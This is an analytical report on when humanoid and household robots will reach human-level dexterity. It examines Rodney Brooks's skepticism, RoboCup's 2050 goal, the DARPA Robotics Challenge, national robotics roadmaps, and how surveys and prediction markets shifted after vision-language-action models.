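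This prediction by Brooks could prove wrong quite soon. By April 2026, Agility Robotics had humanoids working commercially in warehouses and at a Toyota plant in Ontario, and Figure had a pilot at BMW. Judging the prediction would require a customer's accounts and an agreed list of tasks that need minimal dexterity. That list should probably include fitting small parts but not carrying plastic crates.

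The meaning of "humanoid" may shift too. Brooks expects companies to replace the robots' legs with wheels and many of their hands with simple grippers or suction cups, but still call them humanoids. If such machines sell well in 2032, company leaders and Brooks will both claim that their predictions came true.

Brooks bases his warning about walking robots on how mass increases with height. A robot that is twice as tall with the same proportions has 2³ = 8 times the mass, so its motors must put in about eight times as much energy to correct a stumble. If the correction fails, that energy can go into a flailing metal leg. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the heavier body also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Many manufacturers are making lighter robots, but these can't carry much or hold up an elderly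 person.

Brooks's long dates also come from his view of how technologies spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid lab demonstration, and that large-scale use takes decades more, even for most software. He says reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. When a reader suggested these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had believed the same in every earlier case.

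SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very high sustained growth. Bank of America's forecast for humanoid shipments requires growth of about 91% a year from 2026 to 2030, more than twice that rate. This isn't impossible, since new products often grow quickly from a small base.

### Why Brooks thinks video can't teach dexterity

Figure and Tesla are trying to teach robots to use their hands by training them on recordings of people. In September 2025, Figure announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of everyday tasks. Tesla had reportedly switched from motion-capture suits and teleoperation to helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks expects this approach to fail, based on how machine learning succeeded in other fields.

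He argues that in speech, images and language, engineers already knew how to capture the important part of the data before any network learned from it. Speech systems usually learn from sound that has already been processed. Engineers might sample the signal 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the signal into overlapping 25-millisecond frames and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this knowledge came from telephone companies, which had worked out how far they could compress a voice and still have people understand it. Language models also start with prepared data. Software cuts the text into tokens from a list of about 50,000, and GPT-3 turned each token into 12,288 numbers before its main network processed it.

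People have never had a standard way to record touch, store it, send it and play it back, even though human hands depend on it. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles several matches and takes four times as long.

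A video of someone lighting a match shows where her fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when the match began to slip. Brooks therefore thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data, and also that they are training networks to learn the wrong thing. A typical network learns a policy, a rule for turning current sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan with several steps and use touch to adjust it. He is confident that both points will hold for at least the next ten years. He also suspects, with less confidence, that learning is the wrong approach altogether.

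### The case against him

The match experiment also partly supports the other side, because the woman with numb fingertips did light the match, in about 28 seconds. Under Manifold's question on household robots, a robot can take five times as long as a person, so 28 seconds would have been fast enough. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm and had learned the skill with working fingertips, advantages that a robot trained on video doesn't have.

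Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, lists four limits of robots that learn from teleoperation: little or no force feedback at the wrist, poor control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of only about one to three centimetres. He adds that none of these matters much for folding towels and T-shirts. The robot can pinch and pull the cloth, and its cameras show whether the grip is good. Sunday's success with laundry therefore doesn't refute Brooks, and a laundry forecast can come true long before robots have dexterous hands.

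Holson's 15 household challenges are a better test, because Brooks himself presents them as examples of what humanoids can't do. They include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Physical Intelligence managed most of them by fine-tuning a generalist model. This is the best reply so far from the builders of such models, and it came much sooner than Brooks's argument suggests. But the robot succeeded only about half the time, which is too unreliable for the profitable use that Brooks's date refers to.

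Brooks's historical argument also has a weakness. He points out that image-labelling systems relied on a convolutional network, whose structure engineers designed to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. But many later image models dropped much of that structure and learned more from data, so engineers may not need to understand touch as well as he thinks before a network can use it. His argument is stronger on the need for recordings of touch, which engineers would still have to collect.

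Such recordings are already possible on a small scale. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on its joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record contact. If companies can make thousands of such devices cheaply, the shortage of touch data could end well before 2035. Brooks praises the work but thinks it is still far from capturing what people feel.

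Tesla has also changed its plans since Brooks wrote, and now intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They would start from human data and then improve by trial and error, in simulation and in the real world. A robot that practises can learn from the resistance its motors meet, which video doesn't record. Brooks had said Tesla shouldn't rely on video alone, and evidently it no longer does. But the plan requires thousands of hands that can survive constant practice, and Musk has yet to make them durable enough.

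### What each side has to gain

Early dates help companies raise money and hire engineers. By April 2026, investors valued Figure at $39 billion, although its humanoids were still in pilot projects. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Optimus could bring in more than $10 trillion in the long term, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla needs a new source of growth, since its operating profit fell 56% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025, its shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that includes a milestone for delivering a million robots but does not directly reward him for naming an early date.

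Brooks also has a stake in his predictions. His company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take over most jobs in two years. Robust.AI would find it easier to raise money if those investors shared his doubts. His reputation also rests partly on disagreeing with his field. In a 1997 film, quoted in Fernholz's *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, he described his method, which is to find an assumption that everyone shares and "negate that thing". This can be an excellent way to find a research project, but it leads to bad forecasts whenever the shared assumption is true.

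Musk's and Brooks's motives don't show that either side is wrong about whether a robot finger will last a year or whether a robot can do without touch. Motives are more useful for deciding how much weight to give a statement that nobody outside the company can check. Musk has much less reason to exaggerate when he tells investors not to expect large sales in 2027, as he did in October 2026, than when he tells them something they hope to hear, such as that Optimus will be useful by December.

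## Target dates in robotics grand challenges and national roadmaps

Governments and groups of scientists also give dates for robotics milestones, but mostly as goals rather than forecasts. The organisers of RoboCup, the robot football competition, set their goal in 1997, when 40 teams met in Nagoya, Japan, for the first tournament, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They want a team of autonomous humanoids to beat the latest World Cup winners under official FIFA rules by the middle of the 21st century. National robotics roadmaps have much shorter deadlines, some of which have already passed.

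### Why RoboCup chose 2050

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the year of the first RoboCup, and roboticists wanted a harder problem. Football is harder because players must act in real time instead of taking turns, see only part of the pitch, and play alongside ten teammates who make their own decisions. Alan Mackworth, of the University of British Columbia, had already suggested robot football in his paper *On Seeing Robots*.

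RoboCup's target date comes from two historical analogies. RoboCup's *Objective*, the page that sets out the goal, gives 50 years as the time both from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo moon mission and from the first digital computer to Deep Blue. The organisers conclude that a humanoid footballer needs "an equally long period". The first figure is wrong, because the Wrights flew in 1903 and Apollo 11 landed in 1969, 66 years later. Adding 66 years to 1997 would give 2063. A bigger problem is that both examples are successes. Physicists have been working on fusion power since the 1950s and it still doesn't supply any electricity, so an analogy with fusion would not have produced a date.

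RoboCup's organisers wanted a goal hard enough to force a series of breakthroughs, and they admit that a robot footballer would have little economic value in itself. The closest thing to a forecast comes from RoboCup president Peter Stone, interviewed in the BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?*. He called the goal "certainly plausible" but wouldn't bet much on it or against it, which rules out only very high and very low probabilities.

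### How close the robots are to real football

RoboCup's committees revise the rules every year, using plans that cover the next 5 to 10 years. They try to bring the game closer to real football, so that teams can't win by perfecting tricks that work only in an artificial setup. By 2026 the humanoids were playing with the same balls as the FIFA World Cup, according to the Bremen team B-Human's photo gallery *RoboCup 2026* (2026). That year the organisers also merged two competitions into a single humanoid league. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, said in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* that the 2050 goal stays the same but the path to it needs adjusting.

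In June 2025, teams from four Chinese universities played a humanoid soccer tournament in Beijing. The Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament* compares the robots' skill to that of five- and six-year-olds. At RoboCup in Brazil the following month, a team from Tsinghua University won the adult-size final 5–3, after group matches that included a 16–0 win, CGTN (2025) reported. The smaller robots' final ended 11–0, and such lopsided scores suggest that many teams could barely defend.

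A year later, in Incheon, South Korea, the standard match was three against three. UT Austin, whose team took part, describes robots that found the ball and reacted to opponents without an operator. On 5 July 2026, two German teams played the first match between full teams of eleven humanoids. B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0, according to RoboCup's announcement, *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). Both teams came from the middle of three size divisions, so the robots were not necessarily full-sized.

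The table compares humanoid football in 2026 with the game the robots would have to win in 2050. The Beijing figures come from DFKI's *Double Victory in Beijing*, which reports on a tournament in August.

| | Humanoid football in 2026 | Professional football |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually 3 a side, 11 in one exhibition match | 11 a side |
| Pitch | 22 by 14 metres in Beijing | About 105 by 68 metres |
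| Duration | Two 10-minute halves in one Beijing competition | Two 45-minute halves |
| Opponents | Other robots | People |

A professional pitch has about 23 times the area of the one in Beijing, and the match lasts four and a half times as long. Even with perfect tactics, a robot would need much more speed and battery life. The last row may be the hardest to change, because football involves collisions and Brooks warns people not even to stand near a full-sized walking robot. The robots could be good enough by 2050 and still miss the target because the World Cup winners are unwilling to risk being tackled by them.

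The RoboCup announcement describes 2026 as "more than halfway" to the goal. That is true of the time elapsed, 29 of 53 years, but nobody has a measure of how much of the technical work is done.

Progress may speed up because teams no longer have to build their own robots, so a university group can spend its year on software. Teams using humanoids from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics, won all three divisions in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026). However, the players' strength and speed now depend on what a manufacturer finds worth selling, and few customers need a robot that can sprint for 90 minutes.

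### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, launched its Robotics Challenge in 2012 and gave roboticists three years to meet its goals. The challenge followed the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where radiation had made it hard for workers to reach equipment that might have limited the damage. At the final in Pomona, California, in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks worth one point each: drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, complete a surprise task, cross rubble or clear debris, and climb stairs.

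People controlled the robots from a distance, but DARPA deliberately degraded the connection and cut the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time, so the robots had to do parts of each task alone. Every run would still have counted as a failure under a forecasting question that banned teleoperation.

Three of the 23 teams scored all eight points. Team KAIST, from South Korea, won the $2 million first prize with a time of 44 minutes 28 seconds. IHMC Robotics, from Florida, took 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue took 55 minutes 15 seconds. At the trials in December 2013, robots had four hours for eight tasks, 30 minutes for each, and hung from safety ropes. The best robots had improved a great deal in 18 months, but many others fell over, and a healthy person could probably have finished the course in about ten minutes.

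The winning robot avoided much of the walking that caused others to fall by kneeling and rolling on wheels built into its legs. This fits Brooks's expectation that companies will replace humanoids' legs with wheels. It also illustrates a general problem with using contests as evidence. KAIST's design scored well on one course, which only partly tested DARPA's goal of robots that could work in places built for people. A forecaster who reads "humanoid completes disaster course" may imagine a robot that walks better than the one that won.

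DARPA committed to holding a test on a certain date without promising that any robot would pass it, which made failure easy to see. In its first race for driverless cars, in 2004, no vehicle finished the desert course. DARPA ran the race again in 2005, and five vehicles finished. Self-driving cars have spread slowly since then, which shows that success in a challenge is a poor guide to when the public will get the technology.

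### American goals for robot hands and household help

In May 2009, Henrik Christensen, then at Georgia Tech, presented the first American robotics roadmap to members of Congress. According to the Computing Research Association's *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009), 140 experts produced it. They looked 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, with the last period ending in 2024. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, a summary of the project, also forecast that "over the next decade or two" robots would affect daily life at least as much as the internet had.

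The goals in the table are from the second edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), and their deadlines count from that year. The first three goals are about hands, and the others are about service robots, a category that includes household help.

| Goal | Due | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hands with few joints grasp objects robustly | 2018 | Met |
| Hands with ten or more joints grasp objects and do "limited dexterous manipulation" | 2023 | Met in the lab |
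| Hands with nearly as many touch sensors as human ones handle the objects that factory workers use | 2028 | Not met, and likely to be missed |
| Robots in labs get around on one level, pick things up, put them down and open cabinets | 2018 | Met |
| Robots with an incomplete map reliably carry out tasks, climb stairs, clear obstacles and recover from some failures | 2023 | Partly met |
| Robots handle things at high speed in completely unfamiliar, changing places | 2028 | Not met, and likely to be missed |

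**Simple hands.** In the Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2020), Christensen's group named Covariant, RightHand Robotics and Berkshire Grey as companies making major progress in automated picking. The mark is slightly generous, because warehouse robots often use suction cups instead of fingers.

The best evidence on the goal for ten-joint hands is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The hand had five fingers and 20 motorised joints, and it solved fairly easy scrambles 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20% of the time. That surely counts as limited dexterous manipulation, but the goal doesn't specify a success rate.

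The 2028 goal for hands is at risk because of robots' limited sense of touch. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) reports that a human fingertip has 241 nerve fibres per square centimetre, while a traditional robot may have just one sensor per joint. It also reports that commercial touch sensors were "largely unchanged over the last decade". Research labs have built much denser artificial skins, but the goal also requires a hand that works with them. Musk still describes the hand as Optimus's main hardware problem.

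**Household help.** The 2018 goal was modest, since the PR2 research robot had already opened a fridge and fetched a beer in 2010. The 2023 goal combines several abilities. By then, four-legged robots could climb stairs and lab robots could recover from some mistakes, but the goal also requires reliability, which is harder. In 2026, Rivière and Denain found that most robotic handling still took place in labs. Sunday's Memo robot can work in unfamiliar homes, which is a large part of the 2028 goal, but its laundry test was slow and covered only one chore.

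A Stanford University review includes a chart of possible jobs for humanoids, which places home service among the uses that need the most dexterity and safety. Some of today's humanoids are ready for simple assembly and inspection in factories, but according to the review, major technical problems remain before they can work around the general public.

Some of the goals may be older than 2013, because the chapter on service robots describes Heartland Robotics as a new start-up. Brooks's company had that name when he spoke at the 2009 presentation, but it had become Rethink Robotics by 2012, and the manufacturing chapter in the same edition uses the new name. If the goals for hands also date from 2009, their deadlines were 2014, 2019 and 2024. The Rubik's cube result would then have narrowly met the second deadline, and the third would already have been clearly missed.

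The edition also gives conflicting timelines for self-driving cars. The manufacturing chapter sets a 2018 goal of vehicles that drive as safely as people in any modern town with well-lit, marked roads. Two chapters later, the service group writes that the fully autonomous car is "still decades away". Different workshops produced the two chapters, and only the second was making a forecast.

The service group also agreed that robots with full, general autonomy were 10 to 15 years away from a wide variety of uses, which means between 2023 and 2028. Like the goals for hands, this prediction had no test attached. Participants in a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, soon pointed out that the field needed performance measures for robot hands. The roadmap could easily have included measures for these goals, as it did for one of its factory goals. Under that goal, engineers should be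 able to set up a robot arm for a new assembly job within 24 hours by 2018, 8 hours by 2023 and one hour by 2028.

### How the dates disappeared

Christensen also led the later editions. When the third came out in 2016, he compared the grasp of the most advanced robots to that of a one-year-old, according to UC San Diego, where he had moved. The roadmap called for at least the dexterity of a young child. In 1988 Moravec had thought even a one-year-old's level out of reach, so on this rough scale robots had improved somewhat in 28 years. But a child's dexterity is a vaguer standard than the number of joints in a hand. According to a summary in Robotics Law Journal (2016), the lack of flexible grippers was a major limit on adoption.

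For the 2020 edition, the organisers reviewed the 2016 roadmap and assessed progress before writing new goals. The contents page lists 5-, 10- and 15-year visions for robot learning and for teams of robots, but "Key Questions" for grasping and manipulation.

The 2024 roadmap no longer sets dated goals for robot hands. Its manipulation chapter calls for better grippers, denser touch sensors and learning by trial and error "over a multi-year horizon", and doesn't mention the earlier goals. The executive summary, however, predicts that robots are likely to be as common as computers "within the next decade", or by 2034. It adds that, on current trends, this won't happen in the United States. The 2009 roadmap compared robots with the internet instead, and its latest date was 2029.

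Dated goals for a hand's joints and sensors made sense when engineers designed each hand around a particular way of grasping. Once robots began to learn from data, a simple two-fingered gripper with a good model could fold laundry, and the number of joints became a poor guide to what a robot could do. The contributors had reasonable grounds to drop the old goals, but they could have replaced them with dated tasks. Without either, a reader in 2034 won't be able to check whether research on manipulation went as the contributors hoped.

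### Europe, Japan and China

Europe's early roadmap, from about the same time as the first American one, was organised around kinds of robot. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Roadmap to the Future* lists six kinds, including robots that work alone, robots that work next to people and robots that move goods. The American roadmap emphasised abilities such as dexterous manipulation.

SPARC, a partnership between the European Commission and the robotics industry, followed in 2014. The Commission committed €700 million for the years to 2020, and industry was to add about three times as much. SPARC's best-known targets were a 42% share of the world robotics market for European companies by 2020 and 240,000 new jobs. Its technical roadmap graded abilities such as perception and manipulation by level, so that a funder could ask a project to raise a robot from one level to the next. The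 market-share target is almost useless for forecasting when a robot will be able to load a dishwasher, because European firms could have reached it by selling more welding arms, or missed it if Chinese firms sold more.

Goal 3 of the Japanese government's Moonshot programme, adopted in 2020, is to create robots by 2050 that learn and act on their own alongside people and have physical abilities at least equal to a person's. The interim target for 2030 is robots that behave well under certain conditions and that at least 90% of people feel comfortable with. The 2030 target is easier to score than the 2050 one because a survey can measure comfort, though people may feel comfortable with a robot that has limited abilities.

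Shigeki Sugano of Waseda University, whose team is building a humanoid called AIREC under this goal to help with nursing care, has given a more specific date. He told Reuters in February 2025 that such robots might be ready for care homes and hospitals around 2030, at an initial price of at least ¥10 million (about $67,000). This is nearly the same date as Levine's 2030 median for robots that run a household, although Sugano was referring to care institutions, where staff are nearby.

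China set the shortest deadlines. In guidelines published in November 2023, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set targets for 2025 that included mass production of humanoids, breakthroughs in the robot's "brain", "cerebellum" and limbs, and two or three companies with global influence. By 2027, the ministry wanted the country to have a secure supply chain and a world-leading industry.

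| Chinese target for 2025 | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | Met | Unitree and AgiBot each announced totals of about 5,000 robots or more by the end of the year |
| Two or three companies with global influence | Met | Unitree sells humanoids worldwide, and foreign university teams play RoboCup on Booster's robots |
| Breakthroughs in brain, cerebellum and limbs | Partly met | Walking and balance improved greatly, but skilled use of the hands remained weak |

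China did best on the targets that a ministry can influence directly. A government can help companies build 5,000 humanoids by financing factories and buying robots for laboratories and public displays, but it can't directly make robots able to understand an unfamiliar kitchen. The Chinese figures are impressive, given that Tesla fell far short of its own production plan for 2025. But they are evidence about manufacturing, and don't justify moving a forecast for household help much earlier.

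### GESDA's fifteen years

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation with no robot of its own to promote, asks researchers how long their fields will take to mature so that it can warn governments early. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence* reports that experts estimate major breakthroughs in robot hardware need another 15 years of research and development. Interaction between people and robots should mature in half that time, seven or eight years. The page covers RoboCup 2026, so if the estimates are equally recent, the hardware breakthroughs would come in about 2041.

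An estimate of 2041 for hardware does not necessarily conflict with most of the dates for household robots, including the Metaculus median of 2032, because a household robot can work without a hardware breakthrough. Sunday's robot, for example, folds laundry on existing hardware. The estimate is more relevant to tasks that depend on touch, such as changing a nappy, for which the Metaculus median was also 2041. That match may be a coincidence, since both figures are very uncertain.

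The same page has a more optimistic description of the next five years, under the heading "Robots become master manipulators". Better hands and touch sensors would make robots commonplace in shops, warehouses, recycling and factories. Yet the text below the heading describes today's hands as "still a long way" from human dexterity. The heading and the text could both be right if "master" means good enough to sort rubbish, but someone who reads only the heading will expect far more than the 15-year figure suggests.

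GESDA's outlook for software is so vague that it would be hard to prove wrong. For both the 5-year and 10-year horizons, it predicts that robots will "perform increasingly complex tasks and adapt more rapidly to new environments". Its outlook for data is more useful. GESDA expects a shortage of real-world recordings in five years but no significant shortage in 25, because working robots will have produced so many. If a company collected enough recordings by 2031, the five-year forecast would prove too pessimistic.

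### What a target tells a forecaster

People who set target dates usually want to influence those who read them. The experts behind the 2009 roadmap urged Congress to spend more on robotics, and many of them worked at universities that could expect some of the money. They needed dates close enough to interest politicians. The 2013 edition lists spending by rival countries, including $100 million a year in South Korea and $350 million over ten years in Japan. A ministry, by contrast, sets a production target to tell companies where subsidies and orders will go.

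The American roadmap led to a funding program, the National Robotics Initiative, launched in 2011. Robohub's *Capitol Hill event welcomes revised robotics roadmap* (2013) valued it at $50 million, and the roadmap's 2024 edition at over $100 million a year. By 2024 the initiative had ended, and the robotics group in Congress had been inactive since May 2019. This complicates scoring the 2013 goals, which were supposed to be possible "with sustained research and development". Christensen's group could fairly argue that the government didn't sustain the funding. That argument is weak for robot hands, because private investors have since put far more into humanoids than the initiative ever spent, and durable, sensitive hands are still missing.

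Funding is therefore better evidence of when a milestone will be reached than the target date, particularly when it pays for the exact ability being forecast. DARPA paid for robots that could turn valves and open doors, and got several within three years. A forecaster should expect a care robot sooner after learning that a government has funded a thousand home trials of it, but should hardly change the forecast in response to a new strategy document with no budget.

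Editions of the American roadmap came out in 2009, 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024, each before the previous edition's five-year goals fell due, so the contributors never had to report that a current goal had been missed. They were frank about other failures, such as the country's fall from fourth to tenth place in the use of industrial robots, but a list grading each old goal, like Brooks's scorecards, would have been more useful to forecasters.

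Three of the four 2013 goals that had fallen due by 2023 were met, at least in a lab, and the fourth was partly met. The two for 2028 both look likely to fail. Six goals are a tiny sample, and these assessments are open to argument. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that researchers wrote the 5- and 10-year goals by extending machines they already had, but for the 15-year goals described something close to human ability and assigned it the roadmap's last date. This suggests that forecasters can take the near goals of such a roadmap fairly seriously as forecasts of what a lab will demonstrate, but should add many years to the distant ones.

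## How forecasts moved after vision-language-action models appeared

Roadmaps come out every few years and rarely revisit their old dates. Surveys and forecasting platforms repeat the same questions, so they can show whether forecasts changed after robots began using vision-language-action models (VLAs). If these models led people to expect capable robots sooner, forecasts about handling objects should have moved earlier after July 2023, and by more than forecasts about AI in general. The surveys show no such shift, but they were conducted too early to capture the effect of most VLAs. On the platforms, one robot forecast fell in 2025 and another rose steeply in the following months.

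### The models

| Release | Developer | Result that bears on generality |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, July 2023 | Google DeepMind | 62% success in unfamiliar situations, against 32% for its predecessor |
| π0, October 2024 | Physical Intelligence | One model trained on seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks |
| Gemini Robotics, March 2025 | Google DeepMind | More than twice the score of other leading VLAs on Google's generalisation tests |
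| ACT-2 Preview, July 2026 | Sunday | 99.1% success at folding garments in homes it had not trained in |

Each company tested its own model in its own way, so the four results don't form a trend line. They also measure different kinds of generality. RT-2 drew on text and pictures from the web to recognise objects that its robot had never handled, but its developers acknowledged that this taught the robot no new movements. π0 could take clothes out of a dryer and fold them. Someone forecasting laundry robots therefore had much more reason to change their mind in late 2024 than in 2023.

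### The trend before VLAs

Forecasts were already moving before RT-2. The second wave of ESPAI ran between June and August 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), about a year before RT-2 came out. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares its median dates with those from 2016:

| Task | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | 5.5 years |
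| Beat the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| Median of all 32 tasks | | | 3 years |

Some of his 2016 dates differ by a year or two from the survey's combined forecasts, probably because he uses the median answer instead of the averaged curves.

The two waves were six years apart, so a task's forecast date slipped by six years if the expected wait stayed the same. The wait for running stayed at ten years, and only two of the 32 tasks slipped further. The wait for laundry fell only slightly, from five and a half years to five, while the wait for LEGO halved from ten years to five.

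Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, regardless of when they are asked. His best evidence is ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Judges ruled that it had met five of the survey's milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. If respondents were that insensitive to progress in their own field, an unchanged date for laundry is only weak evidence that a new robot model didn't matter.

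Respondents to *Forecasting AI Progress* were already optimistic about LEGO in 2019, so that optimism also predates VLAs. They moved the date for an AI-written bestseller much more, from 2059 to 2034. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, which may explain part of these shifts.

### The survey three months after RT-2

In the next ESPAI wave, in October 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved 1.0 year earlier on average. For respondents who supplied years, Grace and colleagues also report each task's change as a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers.

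These figures are waits counted from the date of each survey. The surveys were about 1.2 years apart, so a respondent who still expected the same calendar date would have given a wait 1.2 years shorter. The last column of the table allows for this:

| Task | Change in the wait | 95% interval | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km | 3.5 years shorter | 0.3 to 6.8 years shorter | 2.3 years earlier |
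| Fold laundry | 0.7 years shorter | 3.4 longer to 4.7 shorter | 0.5 years later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 0.4 years longer | 2.6 longer to 1.7 shorter | 1.6 years later |
| Average of the other 29 tasks | 1.7 years shorter | | 0.5 years earlier |

Forecasts for the three physical tasks as a group hardly moved, while those for the other 29 moved about half a year earlier. That half-year is smaller than the published average of 1.0 year because it excludes respondents who supplied probabilities and uses a different kind of average. Compared with the published figure, the shift for the physical tasks looks even smaller. Laundry and LEGO were also among the 11 tasks whose dates moved later in the survey's combined forecasts. Wiring a house has no earlier date for comparison.

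Running was the only physical task whose forecast moved earlier, and it involves no grasping. RT-2 controlled a robot arm on a wheeled base and had nothing to do with running. The shift may not be real, because the interval for running includes a date slightly later than the 2022 forecast.

The biggest changes were in forecasts about writing. The expected wait fell by 6.1 years for a bestselling novel and by 5.0 years for good answers to questions with no settled answer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the two surveys, and using a chatbot would lead people to reconsider their forecasts for these kinds of task. If RT-2 had been the main influence, forecasts for the LEGO and laundry tasks should have moved more than the forecast for novels.

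Forecasts for jobs followed a roughly similar pattern. The expected wait for automating truck driving barely changed, while the waits for retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers fell by 3.5, 5.9 and 21.8 years. AI research, the only one of these jobs that requires no physical work, had the largest fall, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because longer waits have more room to shrink.

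The survey doesn't rule out a small effect from RT-2. The interval for laundry is about eight years wide, so a shift of a year or two could easily go undetected. The LEGO result is more precise, and even the most optimistic end of its interval puts the date only half a year earlier than the 2022 forecast.

Timing is a bigger limitation. Respondents had only three months to hear about RT-2, and π0 would not be released for another year. Even the 2024 wave of ESPAI could cover at most the first two months after π0's release on 31 October 2024. It predates Gemini Robotics and the models of 2026.

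### Manifold's household robot

Platforms update continuously, so they can cover the later models. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st*, which has a deadline of 2030, went through a rise and a fall:

| Date | Chance | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 40% | |
| 17 January 2025 | 67% | 560 |
| 12 July 2025 | 52% | 599 |
| 16 December 2025 | 49% | 640 |

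The forecast was rising when Physical Intelligence released π0 and falling when Google released Gemini Robotics, so the timing of the two releases doesn't show whether VLAs made traders more or less optimistic. When a trader asked what had changed since August 2024, nobody in the thread offered a reason.

A good model doesn't necessarily raise the price. Traders who put the chance at 67% must already expect several years of rapid progress, so a release that keeps to that schedule is not news to them. Standing orders to buy at 46% and sell at 55% may also have absorbed smaller reactions.

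Part of the fall is what any forecast with a fixed deadline should do while nothing happens. Suppose traders thought in January 2025 that the robot had a probability q of arriving by mid-December. Once December comes without a robot, the chance of one before 2030 should be:

(0.67 − q) / (1 − q)

If they thought the robot was equally likely to arrive at any moment until it did, q would be about 18% and the price should have fallen to about 60%. That value of q is probably too high, because most people expect a new technology to become more likely to arrive as the years pass. With a q of 5%, the price should have fallen to 65%. The passage of time therefore explains between two and eight points of the 18-point fall.

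This would explain the whole fall only if q were 35%. At least one trader was that optimistic, and in late 2024 put the chance of success in the following year at 50%. But few others can have agreed, or the price would have been well above 67%.

The other ten or more points must come from changed opinions or from different people trading. In the Manifold thread, one trader asked why the price had not risen over the past year, and another answered, "because timelines have extended in general". On this account, people became less optimistic in 2025 about all of AI, including household robots.

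The traders also disagreed about whether better models should matter much. One argued that software was the only bottleneck, since a person operating a robot remotely could already do nearly all the chores. Anyone who believes this should raise their forecast after each good VLA release. Another thought the software problems were "so far beside the point" compared with maintenance, because robots were failing from dirty sensors, worn gripper surfaces and frayed cables, and a kitchen adds airborne grease. Someone who holds that view could reasonably keep the same forecast after seeing π0 fold a basket of laundry.

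A third trader wanted to see robots perform well in "arbitrary, unexpected, or adversarial environments" before changing their forecast. Nothing released by December 2025 clearly met that standard. Sunday's test in unfamiliar homes in July 2026 came closer, but it covered only one chore.

### Metaculus's cheap robot

In autumn 2025, Metaculus showed a 42% chance, from 70 forecasters, that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030. By 21 July 2026, the chance had risen to 74%, from 112 forecasters.

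This question also has a fixed deadline, so the rise is larger than it looks. If nothing had changed except the date, the forecast should have drifted down from 42% to about 36%. It ended 38 points above that.

The household robot must do many chores reliably, at any price, while the Metaculus robot must be cheap and on sale but doesn't have to be shown to do any chore reliably. Chinese price cuts therefore help only with the Metaculus question. A model that learns a new task from a video and then gets it right half the time would also be a big step towards the Metaculus robot, but only a small one towards the household robot.

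The contrast between the sites is partly due to the different periods measured. The fall on Manifold took place between January and December 2025, and the rise on Metaculus came mostly after that, with an overlap of about two months between the two periods. Forecasters on both sites could have become more pessimistic about robots in 2025 and more optimistic in 2026, without ever disagreeing about the direction.

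For the same reason, comparing today's prices directly with the old ones would be misleading. With no news since the last readings, Manifold's 49% would have drifted down to between 40% and 46% by early December 2026, and Metaculus's 74% to about 70%. A household-robot price of 49% today would mean traders had become more optimistic over the past year.

Forecasts of a date moved much less after π0 than forecasts of the chance of reaching a milestone before a deadline. In the year to autumn 2025, the expected wait for a nappy-changing robot on Metaculus stayed just under 16 years, though almost nobody new had answered the question. The expected wait for running had similarly stayed at ten years in the surveys. The median date for a robot to match a kindergartner at LEGO moved about six months later over most of a year, so the expected wait shortened slightly.

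### What else could have moved the forecasts

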